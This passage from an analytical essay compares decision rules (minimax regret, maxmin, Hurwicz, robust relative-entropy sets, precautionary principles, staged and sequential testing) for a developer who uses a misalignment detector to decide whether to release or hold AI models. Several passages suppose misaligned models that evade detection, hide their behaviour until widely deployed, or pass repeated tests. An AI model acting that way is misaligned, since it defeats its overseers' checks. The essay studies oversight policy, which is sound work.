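The rule gives 91% or 78% depending only on when the developer applies it. A developer who decides score by score judges each hold at the lowest possible *L* and each release at the highest. Over many models, this amounts to adding the regrets at the two ends of the range, and a threshold of −1.34 minimizes that sum, at 0.77*C* + 0.01*C*. But *L* can't be at both ends at once. A developer who fixes the threshold in advance considers only the larger of the two regrets, and so can accept more regret at the high end in exchange for less at the low end.

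A developer who uses this rule may therefore change its mind without learning anything about *L*. Suppose it has adopted the threshold of −0.77 and then tests a model that scores −1, which it would release under that threshold. The model has about a 1 in 180,000 probability of being misaligned, so the regret from releasing it could be as high as 4.6*C*, while the regret from holding it is at most 1*C*. If the developer applies minimax regret to this model alone, it will hold the model. About 13% of aligned models score between the two thresholds, and the developer would reverse its decision in the same way for all of them. This can't happen under the expected-loss rule, because a threshold that minimises average loss overall also minimises it at each score.

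The way decisions are grouped has a similar effect. If the developer already had thousands of scores and decided on all the models together, it would hold close to 78% of aligned models, because a single value of *L* would apply to the whole batch. If it decided on the same models one by one, it would hold 91%.

Christensen and colleagues take the maximum after the data arrive and then average over the possible data, partly because this makes the forecasts easy to compute. For a developer who will test many models, fixing the threshold in advance seems the better reading of the rule, because *L*, whatever its value, is roughly the same for all of them. But the developer would have to commit to the threshold, because reapplying the rule would favor breaking that commitment whenever a score falls in the disputed band.

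The value of *L* implied by the fixed threshold also depends on the detector. If the average scores of aligned and misaligned models were two standard deviations apart instead of three, the same procedure would imply an *L* of about 28,000*C* instead of 89,000*C*. A follower of Savage would object that a test's accuracy is no evidence of how much damage a misaligned model can do. A defender of regret can answer that 89,000*C* is only a compromise between the ends of the range, not an estimate of the damage, and that a different detector allows a different compromise.

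### Differences or ratios

Regret is usually a difference between two losses, but a developer could also ask how many times larger its loss is than the best achievable. For a model with posterior *q*, the worst ratio for release is *qL*ₘₐₓ / [(1 − *q*)*C*], and the worst ratio for a hold is (1 − *q*)*C* / (*qL*ₘᵢₙ). Holding has the smaller worst ratio when

*q* / (1 − *q*) ≥ *C* / √(*L*ₘᵢₙ × *L*ₘₐₓ).

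The midpoint is now the geometric mean, which is 10,000*C* for this range. The false-trigger rate falls from 91% to 52%, a larger change than switching from minimax to minimax regret made.

The table shows the results for all the rules. The last column repeats the calculation with the top of the range at 10,000,000*C*.

| Rule | Acts as if *L* were | Threshold *t* | False-trigger rate | Loss if *L* = 100*C* | Loss if *L* = 1,000,000*C* | False-trigger rate with higher top |
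|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 1,000,000*C* | −1.57 | 94% | 0.93*C* | 0.96*C* | 99% |
| Regret, after the score | 500,000*C* | −1.34 | 91% | 0.90*C* | 0.97*C* | 98% |
| Regret, fixed in advance | 89,000*C* | −0.77 | 78% | 0.77*C* | 1.6*C* | 90% |
| Ratio, after the score | 10,000*C* | −0.04 | 52% | 0.51*C* | 12*C* | 66% |
| Ratio, fixed in advance | 26,000*C* | −0.36 | 64% | 0.63*C* | 4.6*C* | 81% |

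Ratios have the advantage of making both ends of the range matter. If research showed that *L* was at least 10,000*C*, the midpoint would rise by only 1%, but the geometric mean would rise tenfold. If the developer fixes the ratio threshold in advance, it can also promise that its expected loss will never exceed 4.8 times the lowest achievable, whatever *L* is.

But a ratio depends on what else the developer includes in the loss. Suppose each test adds 1*C* to the loss, whatever the developer decides afterwards. The differences between options stay the same, but the ratios shrink, most of all where the losses were small. With this added loss, the ratio rule applied after the score would hold 89% of aligned models instead of 52%.

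Manski points out that the minimax-regret choice, unlike the minimax choice, depends on the scale used to measure outcomes and not just on their order. He also derives a separate formula for welfare measured in logarithms. Because a difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, minimising the worst ratio of losses treats a rise from 0.001*C* to 0.01*C* as just as bad as a rise from 100,000*C* to 1,000,000*C*. That is hard to defend when *C* is a delay and *L* is a catastrophe. The standard rule already requires a scale on which twice the number is twice as bad, and on such a scale regret should be a difference.

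All of these rules depend on the top of the cost range, and each would hold every model if the range had no upper limit. A developer who uses them has to justify a maximum cost instead of estimating probabilities.

### Splitting the decision

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, argues that a planner facing ambiguity should often divide people between treatments. He imagines a fatal disease, x-pox, that infects everyone in a community. Only one of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either everyone or no one, while giving each treatment to half the community is certain to save half. He thinks either policy is reasonable, but minimax regret selects the split.

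When the value of the status quo is known, the share of the population that should receive the new treatment is the treatment's largest possible gain over the status quo, divided by the difference between its best and worst possible results. For models that score −1 in the running example, release could gain at most about 1*C* over a hold, and its best and worst results are about 5.6*C* apart, so the developer should release 18% of them. Maximum regret is then 0.82*C* per model, compared with 1*C* for holding them all and 4.6*C* for releasing them all.

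This works as arithmetic if the developer has many separate models with that score, because the expected loss is proportional to the number it releases. But it doesn't provide the protection that makes the x-pox example persuasive, where the people who receive the right treatment survive whatever happens to the others. If one released model causes an irreversible catastrophe, having held back 82% of the models does nothing to limit it. Manski recognises this kind of limit for carbon emissions. Governments could set different policies for different emitters, but everyone would still share the consequences because "we inhabit one Earth".

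More often the developer has one model and considers releasing it to some of its users. Whether this resembles Manski's split depends on how the harm grows with the number of users. If a misaligned model harms only the people who use it, releasing it to 18% of them causes about 18% of the harm. If a single copy anywhere is enough for a catastrophe, the partial release has the whole risk and only 18% of the benefit, so a full release would be better than a partial one at every value of *L*. In between are cases where each user adds an independent chance of catastrophe. If a full release of a misaligned model had a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, release to 18% of users would have about a 0.18% chance. But if a full release had a 99% chance, the partial release would still have a 56% chance.

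A lottery would reproduce the split exactly. If the developer released the model with 18% probability, its expected loss would be 18% of the loss from release plus 82% of the loss from a hold, however many copies a catastrophe requires. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that when the data leave enough doubt about which policy is better, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules, and that the ones they study sometimes leave the decision to chance. They accept that randomizing may be difficult in practice, and identify the rule that randomizes least often. Manski notes that the public already accepts lotteries for tax audits, jury service and military drafts. Those lotteries decide which people bear a burden, though, while a release lottery would expose everyone to the risk if the result was release. A threshold fixed in advance needs no lottery, because the differences between models'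 scores already divide them between release and hold.

Manski also favours splitting because it produces evidence. In his example, a school district knows that its pupils complete an average of 2.7 years of high school, and has a new preparatory programme that could lead to anything from 0 to 4 years. The formula first assigns 32.5% of pupils to the programme. As each year's results narrow the range, the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and then 100%. Manski calls this adaptive diversification.

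A staged release of an AI model follows the same plan, and the argument applies well to recoverable harms that soon become visible. It does not hold if the first failure is irreversible, because there is no later stage at which to use the lesson. It also does not hold if a misaligned model behaves well until it is in wide use, because an early stage without incidents is then weak evidence of what the model will do later. Manski's example does not have this second problem, because the pupils had no reason to conceal their results.

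### When an unused option changes the choice

Partial release gives the developer another option, and adding an option can change what minimax regret recommends even when the developer doesn't choose the new option. Montiel Olea and colleagues list this among the rule's known theoretical drawbacks, and note that minimax violates a different axiom, the independence condition of expected utility theory.

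A model that scores −1.5 has about a 1 in 800,000 probability of being misaligned. If the only options are release and hold, minimax regret favours release. Suppose the developer could also hold the model and study it, at an extra cost of *C*. The findings are worth almost nothing if *L* is low, but if *L* is at the top of its range they are worth 2*C*, enough to cover both the study and the delay.

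| Option | Loss if *L* = 100*C* | Loss if *L* = 1,000,000*C* | Worst regret without the study option | Worst regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 1.25*C* | 0.25*C* | 1.25*C* |
| Hold | 1*C* | 1*C* | 1*C* | 1*C* |
| Hold and study | 2*C* | 0 | n/a | 2*C* |

Once the study is possible, the rule favours an ordinary hold over release. The developer's choice reverses even though it doesn't carry out the study and the losses from release and hold are unchanged. The minimax and expected-loss rules can't produce this kind of reversal, because they evaluate each option independently of the alternatives.

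The best reply is that if regret is meant to measure how close an option comes to the best achievable result, a change in what is achievable should change how well each option does. Manski also rejects the premise that a good decision is one that is consistent with choices in hypothetical problems. He wants a rule that does well in the actual problem, with a realistic list of the available options. On this view, the developer with a study option and the developer without one face different problems, so they can act differently without contradiction.

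That justifies scoring release worse when the study is available. It is a less convincing reason to rank release below a hold, because the study is just as available to a developer who holds, and the gap between the losses from releasing and holding is the same as before at every value of *L*. The reply also assumes that the developer doesn't choose the list of options. In practice the developer usually does, and one that wanted to release this model could make the rule favor release by leaving the study off the list.

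## Robust rules for doubtful odds and doubtful losses

The worst-case and regret rules need no probabilities for *L*, but most of their results above still rely on a prior of exactly 1%. No developer can count misaligned models well enough to justify that figure, because any that evade detection are missing from the count. The standard rule combines the prior and the loss into one quantity, *pL*/(1 − *p*), so a tenfold error in the odds of misalignment moves the threshold as far as a tenfold error in *L*.

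Suppose the prior could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, and *L* anywhere from 100*C* to 1,000,000*C*. With both at their lowest, the best threshold is 2.27 and the developer holds 1.2% of aligned models. With both at their highest, the best threshold is −2.37 and the developer holds 99%. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set. By that test, the developer should hold any model scoring above 2.27 and release any scoring below −2.37, but only about 2% of aligned models fall in either range. For the other 98%, the better choice depends on which values of the prior and *L* are correct, so the developer needs another rule.

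### Four rules

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, replace the single probability distribution with a set 𝒫. Stated for losses, their rule minimises

max over *P* in 𝒫 of E*ₚ*[loss],

which is the largest expected loss that any distribution in the set gives. It differs from the minimax rule without probabilities because each distribution still averages over outcomes.

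A less pessimistic rule gives some weight to the best case. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces an early version of the theory behind such rules to a discussion paper that the economist Leonid Hurwicz wrote in 1951. His criterion minimises

*α* × (worst loss) + (1 − *α*) × (best loss),

where *α* is a fixed weight between 0 and 1 that expresses the decision maker's pessimism. Arrow and Hurwicz, in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (online 2011), develop the theory for complete ignorance about which state of the world is the true one.

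The rule of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, takes every distribution into account. For losses, it minimises

E*μ*[*ψ*(E*ₚ*[loss])],

where *μ* gives the probability of each distribution *P* being the right one, and *ψ* is an increasing function that curves upward, so that distributions with high expected losses count for more than their probability. If *ψ* is a straight line, this is the ordinary expected-loss rule. Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin as the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

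The last rule starts from one reference distribution *P*₀ and guards against all those near it. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, a set of lecture notes on the work of Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, gives a version that for losses becomes: minimise

max of E*Q*[loss] over all *Q* with D(*Q*‖*P*₀) ≤ *η*.

*D* is relative entropy, the average of ln(*Q*/*P*₀) when *Q* is true, and *η* limits how far *Q* may stray from *P*₀. This is maxmin with a particular set of distributions. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) develops this link for problems in which decisions continue over time.

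### Doubt about the prior

Suppose *L* is 1,000,000*C*, the worst value in the range, and the prior lies between 0.1% and 10%. If the developer applies maxmin to each model after seeing its score, the 10% prior gives the worst expected loss from release. The threshold is therefore −2.37, and the developer holds back 99% of aligned models.

The result is different if the developer instead fixes the threshold before testing. At a given threshold, the average loss is *m* × *L* for misaligned models and *f* × *C* for aligned ones. When these are equal, the expected loss doesn't depend on the prior. This happens at a threshold of −1.76, where the false-trigger rate is 96% and the expected loss is 0.96*C*. The standard rule would give the same threshold if the prior were known to be 1.7%.

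| Policy, with *L* = 1,000,000*C* | Threshold *t* | False-trigger rate | Loss if prior is 0.1% | Loss if prior is 1% | Loss if prior is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, assuming 1% | −1.57 | 94% | 0.94*C* | 0.96*C* | 1.09*C* |
| Maxmin, fixed in advance | −1.76 | 96% | 0.96*C* | 0.96*C* | 0.96*C* |
| Maxmin, after the score | −2.37 | 99% | 0.99*C* | 0.98*C* | 0.90*C* |

Minimax regret had the same problem with timing. Hansen and Sargent (2023) write in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* that "the timing protocol matters" in such decisions. One repair is to enlarge the set of distributions until the advance plan agrees with the later choices. Here the enlarged set would have to allow a 10% prior for the models the developer releases and a 0.1% prior for the models it holds back. No single belief about misalignment could justify both. Hansen and Sargent (2022) warn in *Structured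 ambiguity and model misspecification* that this repair can make the decision problem degenerate once the decision maker also doubts the statistical models themselves.

The maxmin result, like the minimax one, also depends on how the developer counts a hold. If every hold counts as zero and releasing an aligned model counts as a gain of *C*, the 10% prior is the worst at every threshold, and maxmin gives a threshold of 99% whether the developer applies it before or after testing. The expected-loss rule gives the same threshold under either way of counting.

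Smooth ambiguity aversion makes little difference in this case. If the developer gives equal probability to priors of 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary expected-loss rule already holds 98.3% of aligned models, because the 10% prior raises the average to about 5%. Squaring the expected losses before averaging them, one possible choice of *ψ*, raises the figure to 98.8%, and maxmin raises it to 99.1%.

### A small weight on the worst loss

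Now return the prior to 1% and let only *L* vary. A Hurwicz weight of 1% on the worst loss looks close to pure optimism, but the developer then acts as if *L* were

0.01 × 1,000,000*C* + 0.99 × 100*C* ≈ 10,100*C*,

and holds 52% of aligned models. A weight of 0.1% gives 24%, and a weight of 10% gives 79%. At 50% the rule uses the midpoint of the range and holds 91%, the same as minimax regret applied after the score.

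In this problem the weight works exactly like a probability. A developer with *α* = 0.01 behaves like one who thinks *L* has a 1% chance of being 1,000,000*C* and a 99% chance of being 100*C*. Choosing between weights of 0.1% and 1% is therefore as hard as choosing between those probabilities, which is the kind of judgment that led the developer to distrust averaging. The criterion also ignores any evidence about values inside the range. If the top of the range rose to 10,000,000*C*, a developer using a weight of 1% would hold 79% of models instead of 52%, and if the range had no upper limit, a developer using any positive weight would hold every model.

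Smooth ambiguity aversion also has a larger effect when the doubt concerns *L*. Suppose the earlier lognormal distribution, whose mean is about 500,000*C*, describes the developer's uncertainty about the true value of *L*. If *ψ* squares expected losses, the developer acts as if *L* were about 25,000,000*C*, and the false-trigger rate rises from 91% to 99.6%. If *ψ* grows exponentially, the weighted average is infinite for this distribution no matter how mild the aversion is, and the developer holds everything.

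### Why relative entropy fails for a lognormal loss

Relative entropy measures how easily data can distinguish a distribution from the reference, so it seems a sensible way to decide which distributions to guard against. But it allows large changes in the far tail, where the reference puts almost no probability.

Suppose the developer uses the same lognormal distribution as its reference, and an alternative moves one millionth of the total probability to losses above some very large value *X*. The relative entropy of the change is roughly *ε* × [ln(*ε*/*π*) − 1], where *ε* is the probability moved and *π* is the reference probability of losses above *X*.

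| Probability of one in a million moved above | Relative entropy | Added to the mean of *L*, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹²*C* | 0.00001 | 1,000,000*C* |
| 10¹⁵*C* | 0.00003 | 1,000,000,000*C* |
| 10¹⁸*C* | 0.00005 | 1,000,000,000,000*C* |

For a lognormal distribution, −ln *π* grows only as the square of ln *X*, while the added expected loss grows in proportion to *X*. The developer can offset the extra entropy by making *ε* slightly smaller, and the added loss still grows without limit. So for any positive *η*, permitted distributions can make the mean of *L* arbitrarily large. The rule therefore holds every model, as minimax does when *L* has no maximum.

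These changes are small. In the middle row, it would take about 34,000 independent observations of *L* for the expected evidence for the alternative to reach a likelihood ratio of 2.7. Yet a developer who believed the alternative would release fewer than one aligned model in 18,000.

*What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) proves the general result. An alternative to a lognormal can have an infinite mean but finite relative entropy, and if one such alternative exists, another with the same tail exists at arbitrarily small relative entropy. Reducing *η* therefore doesn't help. Hansen and Sargent's other version of the rule, which applies a penalty *θ* to each unit of relative entropy instead of setting a limit, fails too. As QuantEcon shows, its value depends on the average of *e* raised to the power loss/*θ*, and for a lognormal loss that average is infinite at every *θ*.

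Other measures of distance give different finite answers. If the likelihood ratio between the alternative and the reference may differ from 1 by at most 10% in root mean square, the worst mean is about 3,000,000*C* and the false-trigger rate is 97%. If the alternative may instead make any loss up to twice as likely as the reference does, the worst mean is about 1,000,000*C* and the false-trigger rate is 94%. Raising that limit to ten times as likely gives a false-trigger rate of 98%.

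Measures of this kind keep the worst-case expected loss finite by excluding the heavier tails that worried the developer. Kruse and colleagues show that the first kind, applied to a lognormal, admits only tails that are themselves roughly lognormal, so it assumes in advance that the true distribution has no power-law tail. If the reference already has a power-law tail, the worst-case expected loss may be infinite even under this measure. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and $f$-divergence* (2021) finds that the worst case under the root-mean-square measure then has half the reference's tail index, the power at which the probability of large losses falls. A reference with an index of 1.5, which has a finite mean, therefore gives a worst case with an index of 0.75, which has an infinite mean.

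Kruse and colleagues construct a measure between the two that admits some power-law tails but keeps the worst-case mean finite. The user must specify the heaviest tail worth considering. Capping *L* also makes the worst case finite, though they call the choice of cap somewhat arbitrary.

### Which way ambiguity aversion pushes

A developer who dislikes ambiguity may not always hold back more models or test them more thoroughly. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (Sevim and Felder, 2022) analyses a similar question with the model of Klibanoff and colleagues. A physician can treat a patient, leave the patient untreated, or run an imperfect test first. The results are derived mathematically, not from observing real physicians.

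In their first case, the physician doesn't know the probability that the patient is ill. Greater ambiguity aversion makes testing more attractive when the default is no treatment, but less attractive when the default is treatment, because the physician becomes more willing to treat without a test. In the second case, the patient is certainly ill, but the physician doesn't know the probability that treatment will fail, and ambiguity aversion favours leaving the patient untreated. In both cases, the physician moves toward the option whose expected result varies least with the unknown probability. Testing could increase or decrease overall, because the levels of suspicion at which it starts and stops move in the same direction.

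A developer that releases models by default is like the physician in the first case. Misalignment is the disease and a hold is the treatment, so doubt about the prior makes the developer more willing to use a detector. A developer that holds models by default is closer to the second case, because the result of a hold is known and release is the treatment that might fail. Doubt about the prior still favours holding, but it makes this developer less willing to use a detector.

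In the running example, with *L* at 1,000,000*C* and holding as the default, a detector with its threshold at −1.57 gains 0.03*C* per model if the prior is 1%, but loses 0.19*C* if the prior is 10%. Lowering the threshold to −2.37 guarantees a gain at every prior in the range, but the guaranteed gain is only about 0.004*C*. If running the detector costs more than that, an extremely ambiguity-averse developer will leave it unused and hold every model.

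The effect on holding reverses if the doubtful quantity is the cost of a hold. Suppose the prior is 1%, *L* is 1,000,000 units, and *C* is equally likely to be 1 unit or, if the model turns out to be badly needed, 100. Averaging the two costs gives a false-trigger rate of 60%. Maxmin uses the higher cost and gives 52%, so here the more cautious rule releases more models.

### Protection from error and the choice of the set

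The best-known argument for these rules comes from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 black balls and 50 red, and another contains 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but for both colours they would rather bet on the first urn. No single probability of drawing black from the second urn fits these choices, because black and red would each need a probability below one half. Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the choices by supposing that people consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its worst expected result.

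A developer could have a similar reason to treat two models differently even if both have a 1% prior. The first model's prior comes from careful audits of a thousand similar models. The second model is a new design, and its prior is the average of experts' estimates that range from 0.1% to 10%. The expected-loss rule sets the same threshold for both if *L* is the same, but robust rules allow the developer to be more cautious with the second.

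Robust rules also limit the damage from a bad estimate. If *L* is 1,000,000*C* and a developer trusts a prior of 0.1%, it will set its threshold at −0.80. If the prior is really 10%, its expected loss will be nearly 8*C* per model, compared with 0.96*C* for maxmin fixed in advance. If the prior really is 0.1%, maxmin's expected loss is only about 0.10*C* higher than that of the best threshold.

Scholars disagree about whether a regulator may give something up for that protection. Sevim and Felder cite an argument by the economist Marc Fleurbaey that public bodies should not let anxiety about uncertainty affect their decisions, even if a private physician may respect a patient's dislike of it. They also cite Gilboa and Marinacci's *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2011) for the opposing view that a decision maker is right to be wary of beliefs chosen somewhat arbitrarily. This view applies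 to a regulator at least as strongly as to a patient, since a regulator's unsupported estimate exposes everyone else to the consequences.

The more damaging objection is that the developer can choose the set to get the answer it wants. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it derives the set from a person's preferences and doesn't establish which set the evidence supports. If maxmin is applied after the score is observed and *L* is 1,000,000*C*, a highest prior of 1% gives a false-trigger rate of 94%, and a highest prior of 50% gives 99.9%. A developer eager to release could keep the highest prior at 10% but argue that *L* can't exceed 10,000*C*, which lowers the rate to 80%.

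Under maxmin, a far-fetched possibility can decide the threshold as soon as it enters the set of distributions, whereas the expected-loss rule counts it only in proportion to its probability. This makes maxmin easier to manipulate, although someone using a single distribution can also manipulate its mean. Smooth ambiguity aversion reduces this problem by weighting the distributions, but the developer then has to assign probabilities to the distributions it couldn't choose between.

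Hansen and Sargent limit the set in the most principled way, by including only distributions that data could not easily distinguish from the reference. Someone still has to choose the limit. In an example about radiation from solar flares, Kruse and colleagues set it by first finding alternatives that raised the expected severity by exactly 10% under another measure. They could start from a distribution that other researchers had fitted to a recorded flare. Developers have no comparable record of losses from misaligned models, so they have little data to exclude even the most extreme alternatives.

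## Precautionary rules for losses that cannot be undone

The rules so far treat *L* as a number of unknown size. Precautionary rules also depend on the kind of loss, especially whether anyone could recover from it. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments that face threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The principle does not specify how much evidence of danger is enough, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to act on a detector's score.

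### How much evidence each version requires

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts the minimax rule to cases where it seems clearly right. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* lists Gardiner's four conditions: nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the outcomes, the precaution is sure to prevent catastrophe, it requires very little sacrifice, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. A developer could therefore use this rule to justify a hold only if it had no usable prior, the model could do no damage while held, and the delay hardly mattered. The running example doesn't qualify, because the developer knows that 1% of models are misaligned.

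Steel objects that these conditions make the decision too easy. Rules that often conflict will agree when a precaution with little downside is certain to prevent a catastrophe, so Gardiner's cases can't show which rule to follow when the precaution has a large downside. The rules would also agree in the running example if *L* were known to be at least 1,000,000*C*, since every rule discussed so far would then hold at least 94% of aligned models. They disagree because *L* might be as low as 100*C*, where needless delays are a large part of the total loss. *There is no core to precaution* makes a broader objection to Gardiner, that no single decision rule can capture precaution.

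Steel's account has three adjustable parts: how bad the harm must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what precaution follows. One version would ban any activity that might cause irreversible harm. A milder version would require some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, and would then replace the activity with a feasible alternative if one exists.

Steel limits the choice of version of the precautionary principle by requiring proportionality, which consists of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the less burdensome of the precautions that pass this test. Before holding back a model, the developer would have to check that doing so isn't itself dangerous enough to meet the conditions it applied to release, and that no less burdensome precaution, such as restricting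 who can use the model, would be enough.

According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, scholars of precaution seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility before it warrants precaution. A developer with a detector must then decide what probability of misalignment counts as realistic, which is again a choice of threshold. If a posterior of 1 in 10,000 counts, the developer will hold 52% of aligned models, the same share as under the standard rule with *L* at 10,000*C*.

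In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes one principle for irreversible harms and another for catastrophic ones. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. When an outcome could be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case, partly because people fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. The first principle justifies a hold only if the developer could make a better decision later.

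Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. He therefore distinguishes harms that remove future choices from harms that are irreversible because they destroy something distinctive. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't take them back from everyone who has copied them, so it loses a choice even if no harm follows. The extinction of a species would be irreversible in both senses.

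Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) give the strictest version in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They reserve precaution for harm that could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. When an action risks such harm, whoever proposes it must show that it is almost certainly safe. They exclude small-scale nuclear power, because the damage from an accident would stay local, but include genetically modified crops, which can spread uncontrollably. By this reasoning, the rule would more likely apply to a misaligned model that could copy itself between computers than to one that ran a single factory.

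Under this version, a developer would hold any model that could cause ruin if misaligned, almost regardless of its score. In the running example, a misaligned model can produce any score, so even a very low one leaves some risk. Taleb and colleagues would have the developer change the action until it can no longer lead to ruin, for instance by releasing a model too weak to cause it.

### Risk that accumulates over many releases

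Taleb and colleagues defend this strictness with the mathematics of gambling. A gambler who loses everything can't return to the table, so ruin is what mathematicians call an absorbing barrier. If each bet has the same small chance of ruin, then over enough bets the chance of eventual ruin approaches 1. For example, if each of 100 releases has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

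1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

After 1,000 releases it is 63%.

They conclude that people must treat total ruin as inevitable whenever there is a real risk of it. This follows only if the risk per release doesn't shrink fast enough. If the first release had a 0.1% risk and better methods halved the risk each time, the total risk would stay below 0.2% over any number of releases.

The expected-loss rule already includes the risk of every release, so repetition doesn't justify a stricter threshold under that rule. Repetition matters to a developer who dismisses each 0.1% risk as negligible, or to one who wants to limit the total risk. To keep the total risk over 100 releases below 1%, a developer would have to limit the risk of each release to about 0.01%. If ten companies with 100 releases each shared the same 1% total, the limit would be about 0.001% per release.

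The 9.5% figure also assumes that the risks are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 99% chance that all releases of this kind are harmless, and a 1% chance that each one has a 10% risk of catastrophe. The first release still has a 0.1% risk, but the total over 100 releases is only about 1%. Ten releases without a catastrophe would then lower the chance that such releases are dangerous from 1% to 0.35%.

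Taleb and colleagues call this kind of reassurance the Russian roulette fallacy, because surviving several pulls of the trigger doesn't make the next one safe. They are nearly right when the risk per release is small. If dangerous releases each had a 1% risk of catastrophe instead of 10%, ten uneventful releases would lower the chance that the releases are dangerous only from 1% to 0.9%.

### The value of waiting

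*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* traces precautionary views to pessimism about probabilities that nobody can state precisely, and to giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known. Irreversibility can justify caution without either. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that a decision maker who cares only about expected value should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step if better information may arrive later. For example, a forest can't be restored once someone builds on it, so preserving it for now keeps both options open.

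A developer similarly has three actions: release the model, abandon it, or hold it while running another test. Suppose the model's posterior is 1%, and holding it for the test costs 0.1*C* whatever the result. The test wrongly fails 5% of aligned models and wrongly passes 5% of misaligned ones, and the developer will release the model if it passes and abandon it if it fails. The expected loss from holding is then

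0.1*C* + (0.01 × 0.05 × *L*) + (0.99 × 0.05 × *C*).

| Action | *L* = 10*C* | *L* = 50*C* | *L* = 1,000*C* | *L* = 10,000*C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.10*C* | 0.50*C* | 10*C* | 100*C* |
| Hold and test | 0.15*C* | 0.17*C* | 0.65*C* | 5.1*C* |
| Abandon | 0.99*C* | 0.99*C* | 0.99*C* | 0.99*C* |

Testing is best when *L* is between about 16*C* and 1,700*C*. Without the option to test, the developer would release the model if *L* was below 99*C* and abandon it if *L* was higher. Testing is therefore the more cautious choice when *L* is between 16*C* and 99*C*, because the developer would otherwise release the model. When *L* is between 99*C* and 1,700*C*, the option to test makes the developer less strict, since it no longer abandons a model that is probably aligned without testing it first.

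At 10,000*C*, the test isn't worth running because it can't change the decision. A pass would lower the posterior from 1% to about 0.05%, but the developer should release the model only below 0.01%. A more accurate test, with a 0.5% error rate in each direction, would help because holding and testing would then have an expected loss of 0.60*C*, less than the loss from abandoning the model.

The argument for waiting also fails if waiting costs too much. At *L* = 1,000*C*, the developer should abandon the model if the delay and the test together cost more than 0.44*C*. The argument fails if the developer can learn about the model only by releasing it, because holding it then produces no new evidence. It also fails if release is nearly reversible. Releasing the model during the test, and recalling it if it fails, would avoid the 0.1*C* and would be better than holding it if a misaligned model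 would do less than about 1% of its eventual harm before the recall.

Holding may not be safe, either. If thieves had a 10% chance of stealing the model during the test and would then use it widely, the expected loss from holding at *L* = 1,000*C* would rise from 0.65*C* to about 1.6*C*, and the developer would do better to delete the model. Customers may also commit to a rival's less safe system during the delay, and the developer may be unable to win them back.

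### Testing in stages

Repeating the same calculation at every posterior produces two thresholds instead of the standard rule's one. In 1980 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described this approach for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient. The doctor withholds treatment when disease is very unlikely, treats without a test when it is likely enough, and orders a test first when the probability is in between.

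If *L* is 1,000*C* and the developer uses the test described above, it should release a model whose posterior is below 0.016%, abandon one whose posterior is above 1.7%, and test the rest. In the running example, these limits correspond to scores of 0.11 and 1.67. With a single threshold, the best cutoff is a score of 0.73, at which the developer holds 23% of aligned models and misses 1.2% of misaligned ones. With two thresholds and the second test, it holds 6.8% of aligned models and misses 0.65% of misaligned ones. The average loss per model falls from 0.35*C* to 0.17*C*, including the loss from testing the 40% of models that fall between the thresholds.

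In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed a method for continuing to test while the evidence is inconclusive. In his sequential probability ratio test, the investigator multiplies the likelihood ratios from successive observations and stops when the product passes an upper or lower limit. Among tests with the same error rates, it requires the fewest observations on average, provided the observations are independent and come from one of two known distributions.

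Sequential testing can be worthwhile at *L* = 10,000*C*, where a single test wasn't. Suppose the developer can repeat the test at 0.1*C* a time, with independent errors. The best policy is to release the model once it has three more passes than failures, and to abandon it once it has three more failures than passes. This takes 3.3 tests on average and reaches the wrong decision for about 1 in 7,000 models, for aligned and misaligned models alike. The expected loss is 0.35*C*, compared with 0.99*C* for abandoning the model without testing.

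Independence is a very strong assumption. A misaligned model that knows how to pass a test once can probably pass it again, so three passes would be hardly better evidence than one. The developer would need tests that fail for different reasons, such as an examination of the model's activations followed by an audit of its behavior.

Doubt about the accuracy of future tests also makes waiting less attractive. Delaney (2023), in *The Impact of Ambiguity over Clinical Status as a Reliable Predictor*, studies a clinician who must choose when to give a risky treatment that can't be undone. The patient's condition is an imperfect guide to the outcome. Two earlier studies, one American and one British, used the same scale to score the condition of heart-transplant patients. Among patients in the worst condition, 88% died after surgery in the American study and 16% in the British one.

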